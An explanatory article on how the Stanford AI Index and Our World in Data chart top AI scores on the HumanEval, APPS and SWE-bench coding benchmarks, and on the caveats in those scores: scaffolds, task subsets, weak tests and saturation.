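# Top scores on AI coding benchmarks in the Stanford AI Index and Our World in Data

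## How the AI Index and Our World in Data chart coding scores

The AI Index is a yearly report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). Our World in Data is a free website of charts and articles on long-run trends in areas such as health, poverty and technology. Both chart how well AI systems write computer programs, using scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way so that people can compare systems. The best-known curves show scores on three coding benchmarks. HumanEval and APPS ask for short programs, while SWE-bench asks for repairs to real software. The most quoted figure is the rise in the share of SWE-bench problems that AI systems could solve, from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

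A group of AI specialists from universities and industry leads the AI Index, according to Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index* (2023). AIhub's *2023 AI Index report released* (2023) lists policymakers, executives, journalists and researchers among the intended readers. Our World in Data is a project of the Global Change Data Lab, a charity registered in England and Wales. It updates each chart separately instead of publishing a yearly edition, and some charts go years without an update.

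Neither publisher runs the coding tests. For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI gathered scores from public leaderboards, from collections such as Papers With Code and RankedAGI, and from companies' own papers, blog posts and product releases. It assumed the companies' figures were accurate, though the same chapter gives reasons to doubt this. Outside researchers have sometimes tested a model and found a lower score than its developer announced. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap has been as wide as five percentage points. When Google launched Gemini Ultra, it reported an MMLU score from a prompting method that other developers had not used.

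Our World in Data is further removed from the tests than the AI Index because it often uses scores that others have already compiled. Its HumanEval figures come from a 2023 blog post by Douwe Kiela and three co-authors at Contextual AI. According to *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, the site added its own plain label for the ability each benchmark tests, such as "Code generation" for HumanEval.

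### Marking a program

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in the programming language Python. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a function and a short description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. A computer then runs the function against unit tests, which are small programs that feed it an input and check that the output is right. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and the function has to pass them all.

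One of the problems is to add up the odd numbers in even positions in a list. Python counts positions from zero, so in the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the even positions hold 5 and 7, and the answer is 12. A function that ignored positions would add 5, 7 and 1, return 13, and fail.

Running the code is more reliable than comparing it with a reference answer, because many different programs can do the same job and a wrong program can look very like a right one. Chen and colleagues checked this with BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between texts, and found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

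Unit tests can miss errors because they check only the inputs somebody thought to include. The description of the odd-numbers problem gives three example lists, none longer than five items. A function that looked at only the first five positions would get all three right but could give wrong answers for longer lists.

APPS test results can be scored in two ways, and an APPS percentage means little unless the reader knows which was used. "Strict accuracy" is the share of problems for which the program passes every test. The other measure is the share of individual tests passed, which gives credit to programs that are partly wrong. According to Chen and colleagues, the APPS paper reported the second measure only because early strict accuracy results were so low that they were hard to measure reliably.

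Then there is the number of attempts. Language models answer with some randomness, so the same model can fail a problem once and solve it the next time. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. The obvious way to measure it, making k attempts and seeing whether any succeeds, gives results that jump about. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number of attempts, n, count the number that pass, c, and calculate for each problem

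pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible picks of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Taking it away from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. The benchmark score is the average over all the problems.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. The chance that a randomly chosen attempt fails is C(7, 1) / C(10, 1), or 7/10, so pass@1 is 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. Calculating pass@5 from the 30% pass rate as 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 83.2%, but this method is biased and gives too low a result when averaged over many repetitions of the experiment.

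The same model produces both the 30% and the 91.7%. The effect on a whole benchmark can also be large. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher score also depends on having a way to pick out the working program. The benchmark uses unit tests for this, but a programmer who asks for code usually has no such tests. Pass@1 is therefore more useful for most purposes, and Stanford HAI plots it when comparing groups of models on HumanEval.

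### What goes into a top-score curve

A top score is the best result any system had reached by a given date. If one system scores 60% in March, another 55% in June and a third 70% in September, the curve runs 60, 60, 70. It can only stay level or rise. The June result doesn't change the curve, and neither would a new release from the record-holding company that scored below the record. The line joins results from different systems and developers, so a rise doesn't mean that any single system improved.

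This matters more because systems often take the test under different conditions. The biggest difference in recent years is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts and repeated turns. A scaffold makes little difference on HumanEval, where the model writes one function and stops. It matters more when the task is to repair real software, because the model has to find the right files, edit them and perhaps run the program to see what happens.

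Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives two different scores for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human developers checked for clear wording and fair tests. The score is more than 77% in the report's list of notable releases and 71.4% in the coding section of the same chapter. The coding section uses only results obtained with one scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score reflect the models. Other settings may also have differed between the two results. The gap of about six points is roughly as wide as the spread among the ten leading models in the coding section's chart.

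Using a common scaffold makes the comparison between models fairer but narrower. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, points out that giving every model the same prompt leaves out the quality of the different scaffolds and of prompts tuned to a particular model. People who use AI for programming generally get a model and a scaffold together. The common-scaffold figures are better for comparing models, but the developers' own figures, if readers trust them, are probably better for judging what the best available product could do.

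Even the list of tasks can vary. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page explaining how the research organisation runs the test itself, notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic used all 500 for later releases. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its machines. A system that solved 350 tasks would score 73.4% out of 477 and 70% out of 500, a difference large enough to change the order at the top of a leaderboard.

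Luck also affects the top scores. If the 500 tasks are treated as a sample of the repairs that could have been chosen, a score of 75% has a standard error of about two percentage points. A curve that shows only the highest results will tend to select scores that were raised by luck.

Two further problems, saturation and contamination, grow as a benchmark ages. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates systems. A curve that flattens near 100% may only mean that the test has no hard problems left. A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or their answers appear in a model's training data, which lets the model score well by reproducing memorized answers. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to avoid this. Their model was trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, where more than ten collections held solutions to programming-contest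 problems that also appear in APPS. But they then published HumanEval on GitHub too, so the precaution protects the scores of 2021 much better than those of later models.

### Three scales

The same result can appear as three different numbers, depending on the chart. The simplest is the raw percentage of problems solved, which the AI Index uses in its sections on individual benchmarks.

In its overview chart, which shows many kinds of test side by side, the AI Index divides the best AI score by a human baseline score. On this scale, 100% means the AI matches the human baseline, and 105% means it scores 5% higher. Our World in Data's chart sets human performance at 0 and the first recorded AI score at −100. It plots an AI score *x* at 100 × (*x* − *h*) / (*h* − *f*), where *h* is the human score and *f* is the first AI score.

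Take an invented benchmark on which the first AI system scored 25%, people score 90%, and the best AI system now scores 75%.

| Scale | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage | 75 | 75% |
| AI Index, relative to humans | 75 / 90 | 83% |
| Our World in Data, relative to humans and first AI score | 100 × (75 − 90) / (90 − 25) | −23 |

The −23 means that AI has closed 77% of the original gap. That figure depends heavily on the first recorded AI score. If the first system tested had scored 60%, today's 75% would be plotted at −50, with no change in what people or machines can do. A benchmark introduced when models were already fairly good will therefore show a steeper climb for each raw point gained. Both human-relative scales also depend on who the humans were and how hard they tried, but the charts show human performance as a single horizontal line.

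In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified, measured relative to a human baseline, rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. The best raw score in the same edition's coding section is 76.8%, so roughly a quarter of the tasks were still unsolved. If the two figures rest on similar results, the human baseline must be around 80%. The 60% for 2024 cannot come from the 71.7% in the previous year's edition, because dividing 71.7 by a baseline of 100 or less never gives a smaller number. It must come from a lower score, so joining the two editions into one line would be misleading.

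### Which tests appear where

The Our World in Data chart that includes HumanEval runs from 1998 to 2023 and also covers subjects such as handwriting and speech recognition. Our World in Data last updated it on 2 April 2024 and expects the next update on 17 December 2026. Until then, its code-generation line has no data from the period when SWE-bench scores rose sharply.

Our World in Data has newer AI charts on other subjects. *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) uses Epoch AI data on mathematics, and *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* shows top scores for general knowledge, with a note that only some models saw example questions first. The closest newer equivalent for coding is a short article, in which Our World in Data (2025) reported that the best systems succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks, including debugging,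 that would take a person at least 20 minutes. This result cannot extend the HumanEval line because it measures how long tasks take a person. No Our World in Data chart of SWE-bench top scores was found.

The AI Index has changed its coding tests almost every year. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2023), the summary of that year's chapter, does not list coding among its subjects. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) has sections on HumanEval and SWE-bench. The 2025 edition kept both and added BigCodeBench and a ranking based on users' votes. The 2026 edition dropped HumanEval and covered SWE-bench alongside Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, and Vibe Code Bench, which tests building whole web applications. Saturation explains at least some of this turnover. The 2024 edition dropped several older benchmarks because of it, according to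 Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2024), and the 2025 edition listed HumanEval as saturated.

None of the contents lists from 2024 to 2026 include APPS. The most likely place for an APPS curve is an older chart that Our World in Data listed as "Top performing AI systems in coding, math, and language-based knowledge tests". But the title does not identify the coding test, and the link to APPS is unconfirmed.

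## HumanEval and APPS: short programs, 2021 to 2024

HumanEval's problems are all short, but some were far harder than others for the first models. In three examples from Chen and colleagues, a single attempt by Codex had a 90% chance of passing a problem that asked it to add 1 to every number in a list, a 17% chance on the odd-numbers problem above, and a 0.5% chance on a problem about scrambled text.

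The scrambled-text problem supplies a function that cuts a text into groups of three characters and moves the first character of each full group to the end. It turns "computer" into "omcutper". "com" becomes "omc", "put" becomes "utp", and the leftover "er" stays as it is. The model has to write the function that reverses this by moving the last character of each full group back to the front. A program that runs the scrambling step again turns "omc" into "mco" instead of "com". A program that restores the full groups but also rotates the leftover pair returns "computre".

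### The climb to 98%

Scores on HumanEval rose from the 28.8% that Codex reached in 2021. GPT-3, the general-purpose model OpenAI had released the year before, solved none of the problems. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions reached 37.7%.

Later gains came from both better models and better ways of using them. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model write 100 programs for each problem, along with its own tests. The method runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed, then submits a program from the top group. Two programs that pass the same three tests score 6, which beats a lone program that passes four. The idea is that wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways, so agreement is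 a sign of correctness. CodeT raised the model's score from 47.0% to 65.8% without changing the model.

*Planning-Driven Programming* (Lei, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar method, LPW, with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The model writes a plan in plain English and checks it by working through the example tests in the problem description. It then writes the program, runs it on those examples and repairs it if it fails. GPT-4o scored 91.5% alone and 98.2% with LPW.

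| Year | System | HumanEval score | Help before the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Codex | 28.8% | None |
| 2022 | code-davinci-002 with CodeT | 65.8% | Choice among 100 programs, using the model's own tests |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 88.4% | None |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 91.5% | None |
| 2024 | GPT-4o with LPW | 98.2% | A checked plan and up to 12 rounds of repairs |

The GPT-4 figure comes from Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, who ran the model themselves.

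Each problem is worth 0.61 percentage points, so LPW's 98.2% means it failed three. Lei and colleagues looked at all three. In one, GPT-4o checked whether a sentence began with the letter "I" instead of the word "I", and the example tests didn't show the difference. Another involves sorting numbers by the sum of their digits, but its description doesn't specify how to treat a minus sign. After the researchers added a test to the first and rewrote the second, GPT-4o solved both. The third, about nested brackets, was so ambiguous that neither extra tests nor a new description helped. When scores are this high, they depend heavily on how well the wording of the problems matches the tests.

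### The 100% score

The 2025 AI Index lists a top HumanEval score of 100% for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (HPT)". Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an Anthropic model, and HPT is a prompting method from *Hierarchical Prompting Taxonomy* (Budagam, Kumar and colleagues, 2024).

HPT tries up to five prompts on each problem, starting with the simplest and stopping once the model solves it. The first tells the model to answer as an expert programmer, and the second adds "Let's think step by step". The third shows three worked examples. The fourth breaks the task into smaller ones, and the fifth supplies background knowledge written by another model.

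Stopping there requires a way to tell that the problem is solved. Budagam and colleagues use a minimum score against a reference answer for translations and summaries. The natural equivalent for code is the benchmark's own unit tests. If they used those, 100% means that every problem was solved within five attempts. That would be closer to pass@5 than to pass@1, although both the paper and the AI Index label it pass@1. It wouldn't be comparable with Codex's 28.8%, or even with LPW's 98.2%, since LPW has no access to the hidden tests before it submits.

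The 100% score itself is also open to doubt. Budagam and colleagues report 100% for Meta's small Llama-3 8B too, but Lei and colleagues tested the 70B version, nearly nine times as large, and got 73.2% with one attempt and 88.4% with LPW. The HPT results also contain an arithmetic problem. The paper gives the average prompt level each model needed, counting an unsolved problem as 9.68. Google's Gemma-2 9B failed to solve 9% of HumanEval, so its average should be above 1.7, but the paper reports 1.01. LPW's 98.2% is therefore a safer top score for 2024 than HPT's 100%.

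### Wrong programs that passed

HumanEval scores were also too high because the tests missed errors. Liu and colleagues measured this with EvalPlus, a system that adds more tests. It uses ChatGPT to write about 30 inputs per problem, then generates around a thousand more by making small changes to those, such as adding 1 to a number or deleting an item from a list. It runs each input through both the model's program and a reference solution, and any difference in output counts as a failure. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6, by their count, to 764.

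On the enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, or from 145 solved problems to 125. ChatGPT fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. One of ChatGPT's faulty programs had to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. It sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The original tests didn't catch this error.

The extra tests also changed the ranking. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, was about two points behind ChatGPT on HumanEval and almost four points ahead on HumanEval+. Small differences on the original leaderboard were therefore weak evidence of which model wrote better code.

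Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the reference solutions, or 11%, and rewrote the whole set. The solution to a date-checking problem, for example, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets.

HumanEval's tests still overstated how well top systems performed in 2024. Lei and colleagues also ran LPW on HumanEval-ET, which adds about 100 tests per problem, and its score dropped from 98.2% to 84.8%. GPT-4o alone dropped from 91.5% to 81.7%, so LPW's advantage over the plain model shrank by more than half, from 6.7 points to 3.1. Some of the extra tests may be wrong too, but top systems probably had more room to improve on HumanEval's problems than their scores suggested.

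The effect of contamination on the later scores is harder to measure. Lei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 140 problems from another benchmark, LiveCode, all published after the model's training data ended. GPT-4o solved 45.7% of them, half its HumanEval rate. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could harder problems, so the comparison can't show how many HumanEval points came from memorization.

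### APPS and its three levels

APPS is a much larger and harder benchmark. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) gathered 10,000 problems from programming websites such as Codeforces and Kattis. Half are for training models and half for testing them. The descriptions average 293 words, and most problems require a complete program that reads its input and prints an answer.

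The 5,000 test problems come in three levels. The 1,000 introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string, are solvable by most programmers with a year or two of experience. The 3,000 interview problems resemble questions from technical job interviews and may involve structures such as trees and graphs. The 1,000 competition problems are at the level of the hardest school and university contests.

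The best model in the original APPS paper, GPT-Neo, solved 3.9% of introductory problems, 0.57% of interview problems and no competition problems. Later results came from test sets of very different sizes. *Magicoder* (2023), a paper about training small coding models, used 300 problems, and Lei and colleagues used 139.

| System | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Problems tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
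| GPT-Neo, 2021 | 3.9% | 0.57% | 0% | 5,000 |
| code-davinci-002 with CodeT, 2022 | 34.6% | 8.1% | 2.2% | 5,000 |
| Magicoder's best model, 2023 | 28.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 300 |
| GPT-4o with LPW, 2024 | 87.2% | 65.2% | 34.8% | 139 |

A single APPS score hides quite different trends at the three difficulty levels. Between 2021 and 2022, the introductory score rose by about 31 points while the competition score barely moved. Most of the progress on interview and competition problems came later. A combined score also depends on the mix of problems. CodeT scores 12.2% overall with the official mix, which is 60% interview problems, but 15.0% if each level counts equally.

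HyperAI's online leaderboard, *Code Generation On Apps*, lists CodeT at 47.3%, 14.3% and 6.2%, which is higher than in the table above. The table uses the main results from the CodeT paper, where the model saw no example problem first. The higher scores may come from a separate experiment in the paper, where the model saw one example. The leaderboard has at least one clear mistake. Its entry for MapCoder, a method that uses GPT-4, shows exactly the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for the much older GPT-2.

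LPW's introductory and interview scores also come from HyperAI, but they are consistent with the paper. The three percentages match 41 of 47 problems, 30 of 46 and 16 of 46, which together give the 62.6% overall score that Lei and colleagues report. With only 46 competition problems, solving one more would raise the competition score by 2.2 percentage points, and its standard error is about seven points. The rise since 2022 is far too large to be luck, but the exact value of the last score is uncertain.

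It isn't clear that LPW held the record. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists an overall APPS score of about 70% for GPT-4 with a method called REx. The two methods weren't tested on the same set of problems, so there is no good way to rank them.

Weak tests inflated APPS scores as well. The test problems have an average of 21.2 tests, but about a third of the problems have only two or three. Some of these have only two possible answers, such as "YES" and "NO", so a wrong program can pass by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the GPT-Neo programs that had passed on such problems by hand. They found that 8 of the 12 passing programs were wrong on problems with two tests, and 1 of 6 was wrong on problems with three.

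"Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS" reported a false-positive rate below 1%, dividing the false passes by all the problems the model had not truly solved. The share of passes that were false matters more for judging a score, and it was half, 9 out of 18. GPT-Neo's whole score amounted to only about 56 problems, so these nine could account for a sixth of it. The share should be smaller for stronger models, which have more real successes, but the problem remained. On 8.6% of its APPS problems, LPW produced a program that passed the example tests and then failed the hidden ones. With only the example tests, its score would have been about 71% instead of 62.6%.

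### The end of the series

HumanEval's saturation also shows in the gap between the best US and Chinese models, which shrank from 31.6 points to 3.7 during 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The remaining gap is about six problems. Chinese models did improve, but scores can't exceed 100%, so the gap would have narrowed even if the US models had kept improving just as fast.

Papers With Code, which had supplied the data for the HumanEval curve, closed in 2025, and the next AI Index left the benchmark out.

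The last APPS scores are also a poor guide to what AI can do now. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reported that DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked around the middle of the field in ten Codeforces contests, behind an average of 54.3% of users. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reported that an OpenAI system beat 12 of the world's best programmers at the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals and solved all five algorithmic problems, including two that none of them could solve.

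## SWE-bench: repairs to real software, from 4.4% to saturation

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its repair tasks from software that already has users. The tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it.

### One task, step by step

Each task begins with an issue, a bug report or feature request. For example, a user of a chart-drawing library reports that it crashes on an empty list. A developer fixes the crash and adds a unit test that draws a chart from an empty list, and the project's maintainers accept the change.

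Each task starts from the repository, the full collection of the project's files, as it stood just before the fix. The model gets the text of the issue and this old version of the code, but not the developer's fix or the new test. It has to write a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add.

A computer then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group, like the one for the empty list, failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so they check that the bug is gone. Tests in the second group, which number 51 in the median task, check that the patch hasn't broken anything that used to work. The patch has to pass every test in both groups, so one that fixes the crash but shifts the labels on other charts gets no credit.

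Much of the difficulty is in finding the code to change. The average issue is 195 words long, while the average repository has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files. The developers' fixes changed only 33 lines on average.

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects. They kept only changes that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that altered the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change and dropped any that made no failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

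### Full, Lite and Verified

A "SWE-bench score" can refer to any of three sets of tasks.

| Set | Tasks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,294 | Every task that passed the filters |
| Lite | 300 | More self-contained bug fixes, for cheaper testing |
| Verified | 500 | Tasks that developers judged clear and fairly tested |

OpenAI developed the Verified set with SWE-bench's creators and released it in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and Epoch AI says the process removed more than two-thirds of the tasks.

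The choice of set has a large effect on the score. GPT-4o with Agentless, an open-source scaffold, solved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified. The December 2024 version of Gru, a coding agent, scored 48.7% on Lite and 57.0% on Verified. The SWE-bench chart in the 2025 AI Index shows Lite and Verified scores side by side, including both of Gru's, although Stanford HAI writes in the accompanying text that the chart reports the Verified score. Comparing a full-set score from one year with a Verified score from the next may make performance appear to double when it did not.

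### Where the 4.4% came from

Stanford HAI doesn't name the system behind the 4.4% for 2023. In the original SWE-bench paper, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the full set. It reached 4.8% when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the developer had changed, but a programmer starting on a bug wouldn't know which files those were. A later version of the paper adds Claude 2's score on SWE-bench Lite, 3.0%.

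The 4.4% is most likely Claude 2's score on Verified, which someone must have calculated after that set came out in 2024. It equals 22 of the 500 tasks. It is also about the size we would expect, because GPT-4o's score doubled on Verified, and doubling Claude 2's original 1.96% gives about 4%. If so, the 4.4% and the 71.7% come from the same set of tasks, and the comparison between them is sounder than the paper's own figures would suggest.

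### From retrieval to agents

Those two scores came from different ways of running the test. Claude 2 couldn't read a whole repository at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search called BM25 to find files that shared words with the issue. The model read those files and wrote its patch in a single response.

With a limit of 27,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the search missed every file that needed changing in almost half the tasks. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens let the search find more of the right files, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. The model seemed to have trouble finding the relevant lines among the irrelevant ones. Its patches also had formatting problems, and only 43% of them could be applied.

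An agent instead works in a loop, in which the scaffold lets the model run a command, such as a search or a test, and shows it the result before the model chooses the next step. The first big result from an agent came in March 2024, according to SWE-bench's news page, when SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the full set. The best score with keyword retrieval was 3.79%, from Claude 3 Opus, which was released the same month. No model far stronger than Claude 3 Opus was available, so most of the threefold rise probably came from the agent.

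Better scaffolds explain much less of the later gains, which depended mainly on the model once models could work in a loop. By July 2025, mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python, scored 65% on Verified, level with the best system on the public leaderboard at the end of 2024. Scores with this scaffold also vary widely by model, from 7.8% for Command A to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests AI models.

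### The 71.7%

OpenAI announced the 71.7% in December 2024 for o3, a model that only safety testers could use at the time. Stanford HAI took this figure from OpenAI, and took the others in its chart from the SWE-bench leaderboard. The next entry, at 64.6%, was W&B Programmer, a system that used OpenAI's earlier o1 model.

OpenAI may also have left out some of the tasks. Each of the 500 is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a single run on all of them can score 71.6% or 71.8%, but not o3's 71.7%. Solving 342 out of 477 does give 71.7%, and OpenAI later used 477 tasks for GPT-5. An average over several runs would explain the figure equally well. If OpenAI did leave out 23 tasks and o3 would have failed them all, its score would drop to 68.4%, which would narrow its lead but still be the highest score in the chart.

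### What "close to 100%" means

The 2026 edition reports a rise from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. Those figures are relative to a human baseline, so, as explained above, the 60% can't come from o3's 71.7%. Stanford HAI's appendix to the 2026 report doesn't give the baseline.

There's An AI For That, a directory that collects developers' own figures, lists 80.9% as the highest SWE-bench score for 2025. Anthropic reported it for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. That is well below 100%, the obvious reference point because a human developer solved every task before it entered the benchmark.

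A baseline slightly above 80% would fit both ends of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 would then be close to 100% of the baseline, and the 60% for 2024 would correspond to a raw score just under 50%. That lower score could be from the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, since Anthropic wrote when describing its results that no model had yet passed 50% on Verified. The chart probably leaves out o3 and starts from a model like this one.

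In 2025, the raw top score rose by about 30 percentage points if measured from just under 50%, but by only nine if measured from o3's 71.7%. Both increases are smaller than the 40-point rise that "60% to close to 100%" seems to describe.

Some coverage left out the human baseline. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* reported that performance rose "from 60% to near 100% in a single year", which most readers would take to mean that AI could now solve nearly every task. But the top raw score in the AI Index was 76.8%, which left 116 of the 500 tasks unsolved. AI Accelerator Institute's *The age of AI evangelism is over* kept the words "of the human baseline".

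### One model, several scores

The 76.8% is itself on the low side for the best model of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved it running in mini-SWE-agent, while Anthropic reports 80.9% for the same model. Vals AI also tested the model in mini-SWE-agent and got 76.4%, two tasks fewer than the AI Index figure. The gap of about 20 tasks between Anthropic's result and the other two is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

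This gap varies a lot between models. The table compares developers' figures from There's An AI For That with Vals AI's results in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Developer's figure | Vals AI's figure | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.4% | 68.8% | 11.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 74.2% | 6.0 |

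The five models' scores span less than one point in the developers' figures but ten points when the models use a common scaffold. Other settings may also differ, such as how long each model could work on a task, but the developers' figures are clearly a poor way to rank these models.

Scaffolds sometimes mattered even more in 2024. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard recorded 38.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Verified. An agent that the software company EPAM built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.4% in the 2025 AI Index chart.

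But models sometimes score higher with a simpler scaffold. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. The commercial products were much faster, with Codex taking under two minutes per task and mini-SWE-agent about seven. They may have scored lower because they did less work on each task.

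Changes to a scaffold can also look like progress in the models. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, along with the software environments for the tasks and the limits on how much text a model could process. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly. Epoch AI's default chart now shows only results from after the upgrade, because a line through both sets would show a jump that didn't come from better models.

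The SWE-bench team similarly warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent aren't necessarily comparable. Version 1 extracts the model's commands from its written answer, while version 2 has the model issue them through a dedicated interface for using tools. Stanford HAI used only version 2 results for its 2026 list of Verified scores, so this problem doesn't affect the 76.8%.

### Top scores in 2026

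Anthropic reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and the leaderboard site Steel.dev lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 93.9%. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's top three were Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI then stopped testing new models on Verified because the benchmark was saturated.

In its table, four tasks separate first place from third. A score of 97% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, or four tasks, so another set of similar tasks could easily have produced a different order.

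Even so, some leaderboards are out of date. LLM Stats lists Claude Fable 5 as the leader with 95.0%. Vals AI measured the same score for that model but placed six others above it.

The latest gains were largest on the hardest tasks. During the screening for Verified, developers estimated how long each repair would take a person. Vals AI breaks down its scores by those estimates.

| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
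|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 88% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 75% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 40% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0% | 100% |

Only 45 of the 500 tasks would take a person more than an hour, so a system could fail all of them and still score 91%. The overall percentage is a poor measure of performance on longer repairs, and even the breakdown by task length includes few of them.

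The cost per task also fell. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% at $1.05 per task, while a later model, GLM 5.3 Flash, scored 92.0% at $0.02 per task.

### How fast the scores rose

SWE-bench scores started much lower than HumanEval scores but reached 70% sooner.

| Benchmark | Released | Reached 70% | Reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2021 | By 2023, about two years | By 2024, about three years |
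| APPS | 2021 | By 2025, about four years | No such score found |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | December 2024, 14 months | By September 2026, under three years |

The HumanEval and APPS dates are the latest possible ones, since an earlier system may have passed the mark, so the 90% column is too rough to show whether SWE-bench or HumanEval got there first. In the SWE-bench row, time is counted from the release of the full set, but the later scores are from Verified. Systems would probably have taken longer to reach 70% on the full set, which includes the tasks screened out of Verified.

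The top score rose by 67.3 percentage points, from 4.4% to 71.7%, and then by another 23.3 points, to 95.0%. Only 28.3 points were left to gain at 71.7%, so the smaller second rise doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed.

The odds of success, meaning the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed, have no such ceiling. A score of 4.4% gives odds of 4.4/95.6, or about 1 to 22. A score of 71.7% gives about 2.5 to 1, and 95.0% gives 19 to 1.

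| Rise | Gain in points | Odds of success multiplied by | Failures divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% to 71.7% | 67.3 | 55 | 3.4 |
| 71.7% to 95.0% | 23.3 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The rise from 71.7% to 95.0% is about a third as large, in percentage points, as the earlier rise from 4.4% to 71.7%. It is half as large if each doubling of the odds of success counts as an equal step. But the later systems cut the failure rate by a larger factor than the earlier ones did, so the later rise may be more useful to someone who has to find and redo the AI's failed repairs.

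Odds have a weakness too, because they depend on very few tasks when scores are near 100%. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 of the 500 tasks. Solving five more would raise its odds of success by half, from 32:1 to 49:1, so a few tasks with faulty tests could change the odds considerably.

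## Whether higher scores mean better work on real software

The best systems went from failing 478 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks to failing 15. This may mean that AI became far better at ordinary programming, since the bugs were real, the tasks stayed the same while the scores rose, and the latest gains were largest on the longest repairs. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a June 2025 review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain wrote that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own.

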